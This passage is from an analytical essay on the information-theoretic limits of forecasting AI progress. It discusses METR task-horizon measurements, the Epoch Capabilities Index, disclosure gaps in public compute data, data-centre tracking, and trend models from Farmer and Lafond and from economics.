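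Zhang and colleagues are slightly wrong to say that usable information is less than mutual information for any limited family of models. One of Xu and colleagues' special cases is a counterexample. In it, the forecaster must always report a normal distribution with a variance of ½ and can choose only its mean, using a linear regression. The V-information is then R² times the variance of the outcome. If the outcome has a variance of 100 and R² is 0.1, the V-information is 10 nats, while the mutual information for jointly normal data is only 0.05 nats. The forecaster's baseline is far too confident, so even poor data improve on it greatly, but the final loss is still above the conditional entropy.

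V-information is easier to estimate than mutual information when the rules are simple. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, but it doesn't help much with AI. Fithian's analysis of task horizons covers 26 AI systems. With that many observations and simple linear rules, the bound at 90% confidence is at least 1.9 nats. That is twice the 0.95 nats of information that capability scores would provide about task horizons if the two were jointly normal. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual error may be much smaller.

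The objection does show that the ceiling may be far above anything a real forecaster can reach, because data can fully determine an outcome that is still unpredictable in practice. Finzi and colleagues discuss pseudorandom number generators, which expand a short secret seed into a long sequence by a fixed procedure. The seed determines every digit, but if the generator is secure, no practical program without the seed can predict the next digit noticeably better than chance.

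Their own measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. They acknowledge that it doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to any particular task, so a dataset could have high epiplexity and be no help in forecasting next year's ECI.

### What better methods can do

Catt warns that summarising the data "can only reduce the forecastability ceiling". This is true, but it isn't a good reason to avoid summaries, because real forecasters have to learn from limited data.

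Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied this problem for a program that sorts points into two classes. Each class forms a cloud around a centre in a high-dimensional space. The program estimates the two centres from a sample and assigns each new point to the nearer one. An ideal classifier, which knows the true centres, never gains from processing the data. But they proved that if both classes have equally many examples, a suitable reduction in the number of dimensions lowers the program's error rate (in a close approximation) for any finite sample.

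The effect can be large. Suppose the centres are four standard deviations apart in 1,000 dimensions and the program has 20 examples of each class. Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives the program an error rate of about 23% on new points. Reducing the data to 50 dimensions first, without moving the centres closer together, lowers the error rate to about 4%. The ideal classifier's error rate is 2.3% in both cases.

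In this example, the reduction removes only noise, so the smaller dataset is a sufficient statistic and the ceiling doesn't change. An index such as the ECI also discards some relevant information, such as a model's particular strength in coding. Whether the index helps depends on how much it discards and how much data the forecaster has. In large samples, estimating k coefficients from n observations adds roughly k/(2n) nats of approximation error. With 200 observations, a forecaster who fits a separate coefficient to each of 38 benchmarks would lose about 0.095 nats, while one who fits a single coefficient to an index would lose 0.0025 nats. The index therefore gives better forecasts as long as it discards less than about 0.09 nats. With fewer observations, it could discard more and still give better forecasts.

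AI systems are increasingly used as forecasters, and the garbled signal shows how much a stronger one could gain. An ordinary forecaster who doesn't know about the garbling and trusts the report at 80% gains 0.110 nats over the baseline. A better forecaster who works out the error rate and reports 74% gains 0.120 nats, which is the most that any method can get from the report. The other 0.073 nats are in the laboratory's original signal, and only a leak, a disclosure or independent evidence could provide them.

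A capable AI system might still forecast a surprising amount, because public data imply more than anyone has worked out. A construction permit, a power contract and a chip order may together reveal a training run that no company has announced. AI research is unusual in that many of its secrets are the results of computations. Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a model's size and its training data, before Google DeepMind published them. An outsider with enough chips could have run similar experiments and found the same laws without a leak. In principle, an ideal forecaster could calculate the result of every experiment whose code and data are public, so the public ceiling already includes those results.

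Even the best forecast from public data can't establish facts that the public record neither states nor implies. These might include the mix of data in a company's next training run, or a decision about a release date that managers have discussed only among themselves. A more intelligent forecaster can assign sensible probabilities to such things, but can't learn which possibility is true by thinking harder about the same documents.

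This gives a check on claims about AI forecasters. Developers often test them on questions whose answers are already known, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that various kinds of leaks make it hard to be sure a model isn't using information from after the forecast date. Suppose an AI system answered 2,500 independent questions with the garbled report and gained an average of 0.150 nats on each. The ceiling is 0.120, and luck would typically move the average by only about 0.01, so the system would most likely have seen something besides the report.

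## What public data on AI contain and leave out

"Public data" can mean either a narrow set or a wide one. The narrow set would fit in a spreadsheet, with a row for each model and columns for its release date, estimated training compute, benchmark scores and task horizon. The wide set is much larger because it also includes all other published material.

By the chain rule, the ceiling for the wide set equals the ceiling for the narrow set plus whatever information the rest of the wide set adds. Poor forecasts from trend lines therefore don't show that a well-read forecaster would also do badly, and an expert's good record doesn't show that anyone could match it with a trend line. Anyone arguing about what "public data" can predict has to specify which set they mean.

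### An audit of the spreadsheet

The preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones from trends in compute and capability, but found that the public record couldn't support the analysis without strong assumptions. Of the 62 systems, 27 are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model's parameters private, and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Costa chose systems that were important or that the analysis needed, so the percentages describe this sample and not all AI models.

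| | Compute estimate and task horizon | Compute estimate only | Task horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed systems | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight systems | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both numbers. Nineteen closed systems have no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample, so the gap is largest for the newest models.

The count for open-weight systems is zero partly because Costa used only results from the version of the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026. METR also lists earlier measurements of several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. A forecaster willing to mix versions could find more than seven pairs.

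Seven pairs of compute and task-horizon values are too few to estimate precisely how much information compute provides about capability. If the logarithms of compute and task horizon had a correlation of 0.9 in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from 0.46 to 0.99. Assuming the logarithms are jointly normal, the ceiling on that information could then be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.77 nats. If developers disclosed the compute for the other 19 systems and the correlation stayed at 0.9, the range would narrow to 0.48–1.21 nats.

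Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results in the record (73.2%) come from METR's task-horizon programme, which measured 26 systems at success rates of 50% and 80%. By a standard index of concentration, the record is about as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally large sources.

Measurements from one programme can share the same errors, and few other organisations have measured the same models over the same years. If METR's human testers were unusually slow, every task horizon would be too long, and measuring a hundred more models wouldn't reveal the error. Costa does not present this as a criticism of METR, whose detailed documentation made the audit possible.

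### Why the gaps aren't random

Statisticians can often ignore missing data if chance alone decides which values are missing, but not if the missing values differ systematically from the others. Suppose half of all training runs use one unit of compute and half use four, for an average of 2.5. If companies disclose all the small runs but only a quarter of the large ones, the disclosed runs will average 1.6 units. Collecting more disclosures in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 1.6.

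Costa argues that companies' decisions to disclose compute depend on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. A forecaster who fits a line to the seven complete pairs and applies it to the closed models of 2026 must assume that the older relationship still holds. The forecaster can't check this assumption against the sample, because none of those models has a compute estimate.

Capability data have similar gaps. METR doesn't evaluate every model, and it publishes a task horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable. Reliable estimates are harder to get for the strongest models because METR's tasks are too easy for them. After an update in May 2026, METR's list still had no task horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Developers may also publish a model's best benchmark results and omit the rest. Epoch AI tries to reduce this bias in the ECI by running its own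 tests and by using independent leaderboards, which publish weak results as well as strong ones.

Companies withhold some information because it is valuable. For example, Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment removed evidence that might have helped competitors. Such evidence is also likely to be useful for forecasting, so we shouldn't assume that unpublished facts resemble published ones.

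### How measurement loses information

Even a complete spreadsheet would contain scores rather than capabilities, and a score can lose information in several ways.

The most familiar problem is saturation, when the best models solve nearly everything on a test. On a test of 200 equally difficult questions, with capability measured on the ECI's S-shaped curve at a steepness of 1, the standard error of the capability estimate would be 0.14 units for a model that scores 50% and 0.51 units for one that scores 98%. The error is larger at 98% because the estimate depends on only about four wrong answers.

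METR has had this problem with its task suite. It added longer tasks in January 2026, but in its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. Cotra noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is a standard deviation of roughly 0.64 on a logarithmic scale. This measurement of an existing model was more uncertain than Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year, which had a standard deviation of 0.58.

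We can express the loss in nats. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about a model's true task horizon has a standard deviation of 0.58 on the log scale. If this uncertainty and the measurement error are both normally distributed, a measurement with an error of 0.64 provides 0.30 nats of information about the true value. Halving the error would raise this to 0.73 nats.

New versions of a test can relieve saturation, but they make it harder to compare old and new results. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks. METR re-estimated the task horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the old suite. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes.

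The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but the growth rate rose by 26%, while the doubling time fell by about 20%. Over two years, the old trend implies a 21-fold increase in the task horizon and the new one a 48-fold increase. The uncertainty intervals for the two doubling times overlap, and the doubling time for the period since 2019 barely changed.

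Costa compared the two versions using seven models that METR had measured with both. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating new task horizons to old ones has a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). The slope would be 1 if the new suite had multiplied every task horizon by the same number. At 1.206, a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so multiplying old results by a constant does not convert them to the new scale.

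The slope is uncertain. The seven pairs in METR's January announcement give a slope of about 1.26, possibly because METR later corrected some of the estimates. Costa calculates that it would take about 31 shared models to reliably detect a 10% departure from a slope of 1.

Conclusions drawn from benchmark scores also depend on the scale used. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 for the raw percentages but 0.98 for the log odds. MMLU-Pro may therefore appear to spread models further apart when scores are compared as percentages, but to be just harder when they are compared as log odds.

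These revisions also complicate tests of past forecasts. A forecaster in December 2025 had only the old estimate for GPT-5. Anyone who now tests a forecasting method as of that date must use the figures available then, or the method will benefit from information that nobody had at the time.

Scores also depend on how testers run the model. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a task horizon of 94 minutes with the old testing software and 78 with the new. Spending limits can matter too. For example, one model might solve 40% of tasks with a budget of $1 per task and 45% with $100, while another solves 30% and 70%. Their ranking then depends on the budget, which a table with one score per model would not show. Costa warns that tests with a fixed budget can understate what models can do or rank them in the wrong order.

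### One set of results, several task horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) warned that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. Two months later, METR (2026) recalculated its task horizons under different assumptions. The estimates changed most for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% task horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Treat all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
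| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Exclude tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Exclude public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour result is odd because giving the model extra successes *lowers* its task horizon. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task. When the model does fail a few, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make those failures less improbable, so the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Changing those failures to successes makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

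Errors in the human times matter because METR often has to estimate how long a task takes people. In their analysis of task horizons, Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of its tasks, and METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR adjusts for this but considers the adjustment very uncertain.

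Other changes raise the estimates. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises task horizons by 28–47%, because the standard method averages only the successful ones.

The gap between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at METR's post-2023 rate. METR found that most reasonable ways of doing the analysis give results within its published confidence intervals. It considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR also publishes its raw results, which contain more information than the headline figure, so forecasters can redo the analysis.

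### What the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps and discards

The ECI links many benchmarks so that it doesn't rely on a single one. For example, suppose every benchmark has a steepness of 1, and we set the difficulty of an easy benchmark at zero. Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 1. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above model B's capability, at 3. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. Models A and C have no benchmark in common, but we can still compare them through model B, and they are three units apart.

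The link depends on the accuracy of model B's scores. If model B had scored 90% on the easy benchmark instead of 88%, its estimated capability would be 2.2, and the estimates for the hard benchmark and model C would also rise by 0.2. The real index reduces this risk by using many overlapping models and fitting all the estimates at once. It includes only models with at least four benchmark results.

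The links are weakest at the frontier, where few models have done well on the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think this probably causes their method to overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks.

The index keeps what the benchmarks have in common, which is quite informative about task horizons. The median single benchmark accounted for 62% of the variation in log task horizons, while Ho and colleagues' capability score accounted for 85%. If the data were jointly normal, these figures would correspond to 0.48 and 0.95 nats of information. The comparison is rough because individual benchmarks shared few models with METR's data.

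The index discards differences between skills. A model that is very good at mathematics and mediocre at everything else may have the same ECI as a model that is fairly good at everything. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The mathematics score is better suited to predicting a mathematical result, while the general index may be enough for forecasting the record ECI.

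An index also can't include what the benchmarks never measured. Most public benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark. According to METR's *Notes*, human maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that requires more judgement. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the results useful. A forecaster who had only the usual benchmark scores might not have expected this.

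### Public data about the future

Benchmark scores describe models that already exist, but the wide public set also contains plans. A developer that wants much more compute in 2028 has to raise money, order chips, find electricity and put up buildings, and outsiders can see much of this.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a data centre under construction for OpenAI's use and projects that it will have the computing power of about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in the last quarter of 2028. The H100 is a common unit for comparing AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the data centre of that name, the largest in operation, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s.

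The narrow set leaves out building plans like these, which can be used to check a trend it does contain. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the record kept doubling at that rate for two years from Colossus 2, it would reach about 16 million H100-equivalents. The New Mexico site would provide only a third of that, so the trend will slow unless someone builds a much larger site.

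Researchers can estimate a site's capacity even when its owner discloses little. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts for AI computing equipment, but only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

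Coverage is still far from complete. In July 2026, Epoch AI's database listed more than 60 large sites, which together accounted for about 27% of the world's AI computing power (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By November 18, the list had grown to 96 sites, 20 of them under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The map also marks eight projects that local people or courts have contested, blocked or stopped, so a plan is good evidence of future capacity but not a guarantee.

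It is harder to predict how companies will use the capacity. Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI and Reflection all use Colossus 2, and its size doesn't reveal how much of it each company gets or whether they use it to train models or to serve customers. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* estimated that a leading training run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. It projected that the compute for such runs would grow four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold. At those rates, it would take another five to seven years before a single run needed all the world's AI chips. Until then, the total number of chips sets only a loose limit on the largest run, and a company could greatly increase its training compute by giving one model a larger share of its chips.

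What developers will achieve with the compute is even less certain. Epoch AI expects steady progress on benchmarks where models have already begun to improve, but considers breakthroughs in areas where AI still struggles "inherently hard to predict". The construction of a data center provides no evidence about which training methods researchers will have discovered by the time it opens.

Data that predict compute well may predict capability much less well. Suppose differences in compute account for half of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about capability in 2028, and new methods, which are independent of compute, account for the other half. If the variables are jointly normal and data on construction and chip orders remove 90% of the variance in compute, those data provide 1.15 nats of information about compute but only 0.30 nats about capability. Even perfect knowledge of compute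 would provide only 0.35 nats about capability.

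## How the ceiling changes with the forecast horizon

The ceilings of 1.15 nats for compute and 0.30 nats for capability were for 2028 only. The same public data would have a different ceiling for next quarter and another for 2031. Catt defines the *forecastability profile*, F(h), as the ceiling for an outcome h steps ahead.

### A series that returns to its mean

The simplest profile belongs to a series that tends back toward a fixed average, as a country's GDP growth roughly does:

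Y(t) = φY(t−1) + noise

Y is the distance from the average, and φ is the share of that distance that remains, on average, one step later. After h steps the remaining share is φ^h, which is also the correlation between today's value and the value h steps ahead. R² is therefore φ^(2h), and if the noise is normally distributed, converting R² to nats gives

F(h) = −½ ln(1 − φ^(2h))

For φ = 0.95, the profile falls steadily:

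| Steps ahead | Ceiling (nats) | Standard deviation of the best forecast, as a share of the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 80% |
| 30 | 0.02 | 98% |

With the same φ, the ceiling from Catt's formula drops below 0.5 nats at the fifth step and below 0.1 at the seventeenth. Catt's text gives higher figures (more than 0.5 nats through ten steps and more than 0.1 past thirty), which contradict the formula.

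The baseline for this series has the same width at every forecast horizon, so a lower ceiling means a more uncertain forecast. As the ceiling falls, the best forecast gets wider until it is almost the same as the baseline.

Catt also describes a ceiling that falls and then rises as the horizon lengthens. In a monthly series with an annual pattern, a forecaster who sees only the latest month has a ceiling of 0.14 nats one month ahead, 0.0004 nats at six months and 0.51 nats at twelve, because next December will resemble this December more than next June will. This peak at twelve months exists only because the forecaster has so little data, although Catt treats such peaks as a general feature of seasonal series. A forecaster who sees the last thirteen months has a ceiling of 0.65 nats at one month and 0.51 nats at both six and twelve.

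If a series is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't depend on the calendar date, and the forecaster has its complete history, the ceiling can't rise as the forecast horizon lengthens. Forecasting a given month from further back means working without the most recent part of that history.

### The maximum useful horizon

A forecaster may decide that gains below some threshold aren't worth the effort. Catt defines the maximum informative horizon as the longest forecast horizon with a gain above that threshold. For φ = 0.95, this horizon is 16 steps with a threshold of 0.1 nats and 38 steps with a threshold of 0.01 nats.

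Economists have a similar idea called the "content horizon", beyond which a forecast provides no more information than the long-run average. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada study, estimates this horizon for various economic variables. Many published forecasts extend beyond it, often far beyond.

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, developed statistical tests for how far ahead forecasts remain informative. They count a forecast as informative if its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the outcome. They applied the tests to professional economists' average forecasts, made up to six quarters ahead, for the G7 countries and the euro area. Forecasts of GDP growth were informative for only about two quarters ahead.

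This doesn't prove that the ceiling is zero at three quarters. The economists may have used good data badly, and a test on a short record can miss a small gain. The limit also depends on how the question defines growth. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier research in which forecasts of growth from one quarter to the next were barely informative beyond one quarter, while forecasts of growth over a full year were informative for about four quarters. Growth over the year ending next quarter includes three quarters that have already happened. Similarly, when a question asked in December is about the ECI's gain in the year to March, about three-quarters of that year has already passed.

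### Why AI needs a different baseline

These tests compare forecasts with a long-run average, but the main measures of AI progress don't have a stable one. The record ECI can't fall unless Epoch AI revises old scores, and the computing power of the world's AI chips has grown every year. A past value picked at random would therefore be a poor forecast of next year's value.

As φ approaches 1 and the series takes longer to return to its mean, the ceiling rises even though the best forecast gets slightly worse. The ceiling at four steps is 0.54 nats for φ = 0.95, 1.28 for φ = 0.99 and 2.42 for φ = 0.999, while the best forecast's standard deviation rises from 1.86 to 2.00 times that of the noise. The ceiling rises only because the baseline gets wider. At φ = 1 the series never returns to a mean, so the baseline is infinitely wide and the ceiling is infinite.

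R² has the same defect. Breitung and Knüppel point out that for a series that never returns to its mean, R² measured against that mean approaches 1 as the record gets longer, regardless of how good the forecasts are. A high R² for a trend in AI capabilities is therefore weak evidence that anyone can forecast them.

Catt's results still hold for such a series at each date, but someone has to choose a baseline from several reasonable candidates.

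One is the forecast that nothing will change, which economists often use for series that wander in no particular direction.

Another baseline is an older forecast of the same outcome. Diebold and Kilian propose this baseline in *Measuring Predictability*, and it works for trending series as long as the older forecast has a finite horizon. They define predictability as one minus the ratio of the newer forecast's expected loss to the older one's. If a series is a random walk with a known trend, a one-year-ahead forecast has half the error variance of a two-year-ahead forecast, so its predictability is 50%. For normally distributed errors, that is a gain of 0.35 nats of information.

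Diebold and Kilian applied the measure to US investment, using forecasts made ten years ahead as the baseline. Private investment was almost 80% predictable one quarter ahead, about 20% predictable one year ahead and essentially unpredictable beyond two years. Investment in structures was still more than 20% predictable after five years.

A third possible baseline is a forecaster who knows today's level and has a rough idea of how fast technologies improve (a prior, in statistical terms), but hasn't looked at this technology's record. We need a model of a growing series to see how the choice of baseline changes the ceiling.

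### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple model on the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to beer. It is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks are random, with standard deviation K. In a random walk, a shock is permanent, and later progress starts from the new level. The usual alternative, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the cost, treats each deviation from the line as temporary.

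To forecast h years ahead, Farmer and Lafond extend today's cost at the average rate of the last m years. There are two sources of error. The future shocks accumulate and contribute a variance of K²h. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, by an amount with variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats this mistake every year, which contributes K²h²/m. The total is

error variance = K²(h + h²/m)

With five years of data, the variance is 1.2K² at one year, 10K² at five and 100K² at twenty. The two sources of variance contribute equally when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. At twenty years, the error in the drift accounts for 80% of the variance.

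Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or pretending to be at a past date and forecasting what came next. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they forecast every later year in the record from every possible starting year, using five yearly changes at a time. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than twenty years ahead.

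The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the simple formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. If the errors were normal, this overconfidence would have lowered the log score of a forecaster using the formula by about 0.15 nats per forecast. Farmer and Lafond got a good match at nearly all horizons by letting each year's shock carry over partly into the next, with a strength of 0.63. They chose this number to fit the errors, so the match in overall size isn't an independent test, but it is more impressive that one number worked for twenty different horizons. Estimating the number directly from the cost records gave only about 0.25, which their tests rejected.

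Forecasts also improved as the past data increased from four years to sixteen, as we would expect if each technology improves at a fairly stable rate. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although the bias wasn't statistically significant for horizons up to eleven years.

The choice of technologies makes these results look somewhat better than they should. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that weren't improving, such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. They judged improvement from each technology's whole record, including the years they then forecast, so a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

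Their forecast for solar panels shows how much uncertainty can remain around a strong trend. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. From those 33 years of data, the model forecasts a median price of about $0.15 in 2030, but it also gives a 5% chance that the price will be no lower than in 2013.

Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. A straight line relating K to the rate of improvement had an R² of 0.87. If AI follows the same pattern, its progress will be rapid but hard to forecast precisely. METR's doubling time of 131 days for task horizons equals growth of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms, while the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year. Extrapolating Farmer and Lafond's two fitted curves to 1.93 gives yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.8 or 1.5, depending on the curve. Neither number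 is reliable so far outside the data, especially since the data measure costs rather than task horizons.

Some evidence from economics suggests that random walks can describe long-range uncertainty well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested six models on ten economic variables from many countries. For variables that plausibly have no fixed average, a random walk was reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning that outcomes fell inside its stated ranges about as often as they should. Well-calibrated ranges can still be too wide to be of much use. In a 2024 version of the paper, no model was well calibrated at 50 years.

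### One forecast, three ceilings

We can compare the baselines using a made-up example. Suppose the logarithm of some measure of AI capability follows a random walk with a fixed growth rate and normal shocks with a standard deviation of K per quarter. Before seeing any data, everyone has the same normal prior for the growth rate, with a mean of K per quarter and a variance of K².

A baseline forecaster who knows today's level and has only this prior faces a variance of K²(h + h²) at h quarters. The prior is worth as much as one quarter of data, so someone who also has m quarters of data faces a variance of K²(h + h²/(m+1)). The ceiling is half the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

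F(h) = ½ ln[(1 + h) / (1 + h/(m+1))]

The table uses eight quarters of data and adds the other two baselines. The no-change forecaster expects no growth and allows only for the accumulated shocks. The year-old forecast is the best that could be made a year earlier from the same prior and the four quarters of data then available.

| Forecast horizon | Standard deviation of the best forecast | Gain over no change (nats) | Gain over the prior (nats) | Gain over a year-old forecast (nats) |
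|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.05K | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.10 |
| 4 quarters | 2.40K | 3.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 20 quarters | 8.03K | 19.41 | 0.94 | 0.39 |

Each row describes a single forecast, but the gain at twenty quarters ranges from 0.39 to 19.41 nats depending on the baseline. As the horizon lengthens, the gain rises against two of the baselines and falls against the third.

The gain over the no-change baseline is very large at long horizons because that baseline rules out growth that everyone expects. A forecaster could achieve most of the 19.41-nat gain without looking at the data.

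The gain over the prior is a better measure of what the eight quarters of data contribute. It rises with the forecast horizon because a forecaster who is unsure of the growth rate will be only slightly wrong after one quarter but may be very wrong after five years. Once we know today's level, the data help predict the future only through the growth rate. They provide ½ ln 9, or 1.10 nats, of information about that rate, and by the data processing inequality they can't provide more than that about any later outcome. The gain approaches this limit as the horizon gets longer.

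The gain over a year-old forecast measures the value of the last four quarters of data. Much of this gain comes from knowing the current level, which helps a lot in forecasting next quarter but much less after five years of further shocks. The newer data also improve the estimate of the growth rate. At very long horizons, only the better growth estimate contributes to the gain, which levels off at 0.29 nats.

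Climate predictions also depend more on the current state at first and more on the trend later. Branstator and Teng (2010), in *Two Limits of Initial-value Decadal Predictability in a CGCM*, ran a climate model 40 times from the same ocean conditions with slightly different weather. They compared how much information the starting conditions and rising greenhouse gases each provided about the temperature of the upper ocean. The starting conditions provided more for about seven years and had no influence after about a decade. The information from greenhouse gases kept growing, but Branstator and Teng measured it against a climate that stayed as it was in 1999, much like the no-change baseline. They also gave the model the future greenhouse gas concentrations, whereas a forecaster of AI has to estimate the trend from a short record.

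### Larger gains and less certainty

In the example, as the horizon lengthens from one quarter to twenty, the gain over the prior more than triples, while the standard deviation of the forecast grows almost eightfold. The forecaster becomes less certain about the outcome but moves further ahead of the baseline, because the baseline's standard deviation grows even faster, from 1.41K to 20.5K.

As a rough calibration, setting K to 0.24 for the logarithm of the task horizon makes the one-year forecast about as wide as Cotra's forecast from January 2026. About two-thirds of the time, the task horizon would then be within a factor of 1.3 of the median after one quarter, 1.8 after one year and 7 after five years. If the five-year median were 1,000 hours, that range would be about 140 to 7,000 hours, even though the forecast improves most on the prior at five years.

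The gain can also be small because the forecaster already knew a lot. Suppose that experience with similar technologies had narrowed the prior's standard deviation from K to a fifth of K. At twenty quarters, the same eight quarters of data would then add only 0.06 nats, but the final forecast would have a standard deviation of 5.7K instead of 8.03K. With a vague prior that has a standard deviation of 5K, the data would add 2.48 nats, the most of the three cases, but the final forecast would also be the least precise, with a standard deviation of 8.4K.

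More data would help only up to a point. Even a forecaster who knew the growth rate exactly would make forecasts with a standard deviation of 4.47K at twenty quarters, because nobody can know future shocks. That forecaster would gain 1.52 nats over the original prior, compared with 0.94 for someone with eight quarters of data.

Setting a maximum useful horizon in nats can lead to absurd conclusions for a series like this. At 50 years, or 200 quarters, the forecast gains 1.08 nats over the original prior, so a forecaster who requires at least 0.1 nats would judge it well worth making. But its standard deviation would be 68K, a factor of more than ten million if K is 0.24. This assumes that the growth rate never changes.

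## Where non-stationarity breaks the assumptions

In the trend example, eight quarters of data still looked useful fifty years ahead because the growth rate never changed, but real growth rates do. Economists call a change in the process behind a series a structural break. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) lists structural breaks, unexpected shocks, and late or missing data as three reasons why economic forecasts fail.

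Every growing series is non-stationary, because its likely values depend on the date. This does little harm if the growth follows a fixed rule that forecasters can learn. A change in that rule does more harm, because it makes old data misleading without warning.

### What fails without stationarity

The ceiling still holds under non-stationarity. The proof that mutual information is the largest possible improvement averages over all possible values of the data and the outcome on one forecast date. Neither this proof nor the data processing inequality requires comparing different dates. As Catt notes, these results hold separately for each combination of forecast date and forecast horizon.

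Under non-stationarity, the profile F(h) depends on when the forecast is made as well as on the horizon. The one-year ceiling might be 0.6 nats for a forecast made in 2022 and 0.2 for one made in 2026. A forecaster also can't safely estimate today's ceiling, or today's probabilities, from past data.

Suppose a signal about yes/no questions with even odds is right 80% of the time for several years and then, after a break, only 60% of the time. The ceiling is 0.193 nats before the break and 0.020 nats after it. A forecaster who still trusts the signal at 80% after the break will have an expected loss of 0.778 nats, which is 0.085 nats worse than forecasting 50% every time. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two periods gives an accuracy of 70% and a ceiling of 0.082 nats, which is wrong for both periods.

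At least two of the formal results need stationarity, although Catt writes that only the formula for the ceiling one step ahead does. The proof that a periodic series has a periodic profile also needs it, because it assumes that the baseline's entropy is the same at every date, which isn't true of a series that keeps growing.

### Whose probabilities?

The theorem requires a joint probability distribution for the data and the outcome. We can't repeat AI history the way we can repeat a coin toss, so it isn't obvious what the "true" probability of a 40-hour task horizon would be. There are at least three possible answers.

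One possibility is that AI progress is a physical process with objective probabilities, like radioactive decay. The ceiling on predictability is then a property of the world, but nobody can measure it from a single run. Climate scientists can restart a simulation forty times from nearly the same conditions, as Branstator and Teng did, but nobody can rerun the AI industry.

Another is that probabilities are frequencies in a reference class, such as the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied. This gives numbers that anyone can check, but they depend on which technologies are included. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that weren't clearly improving, and including them would make stagnation look more likely. AI may also be a poor fit for the class, since task horizons have grown more than twice as fast as the fastest technology in it improved.

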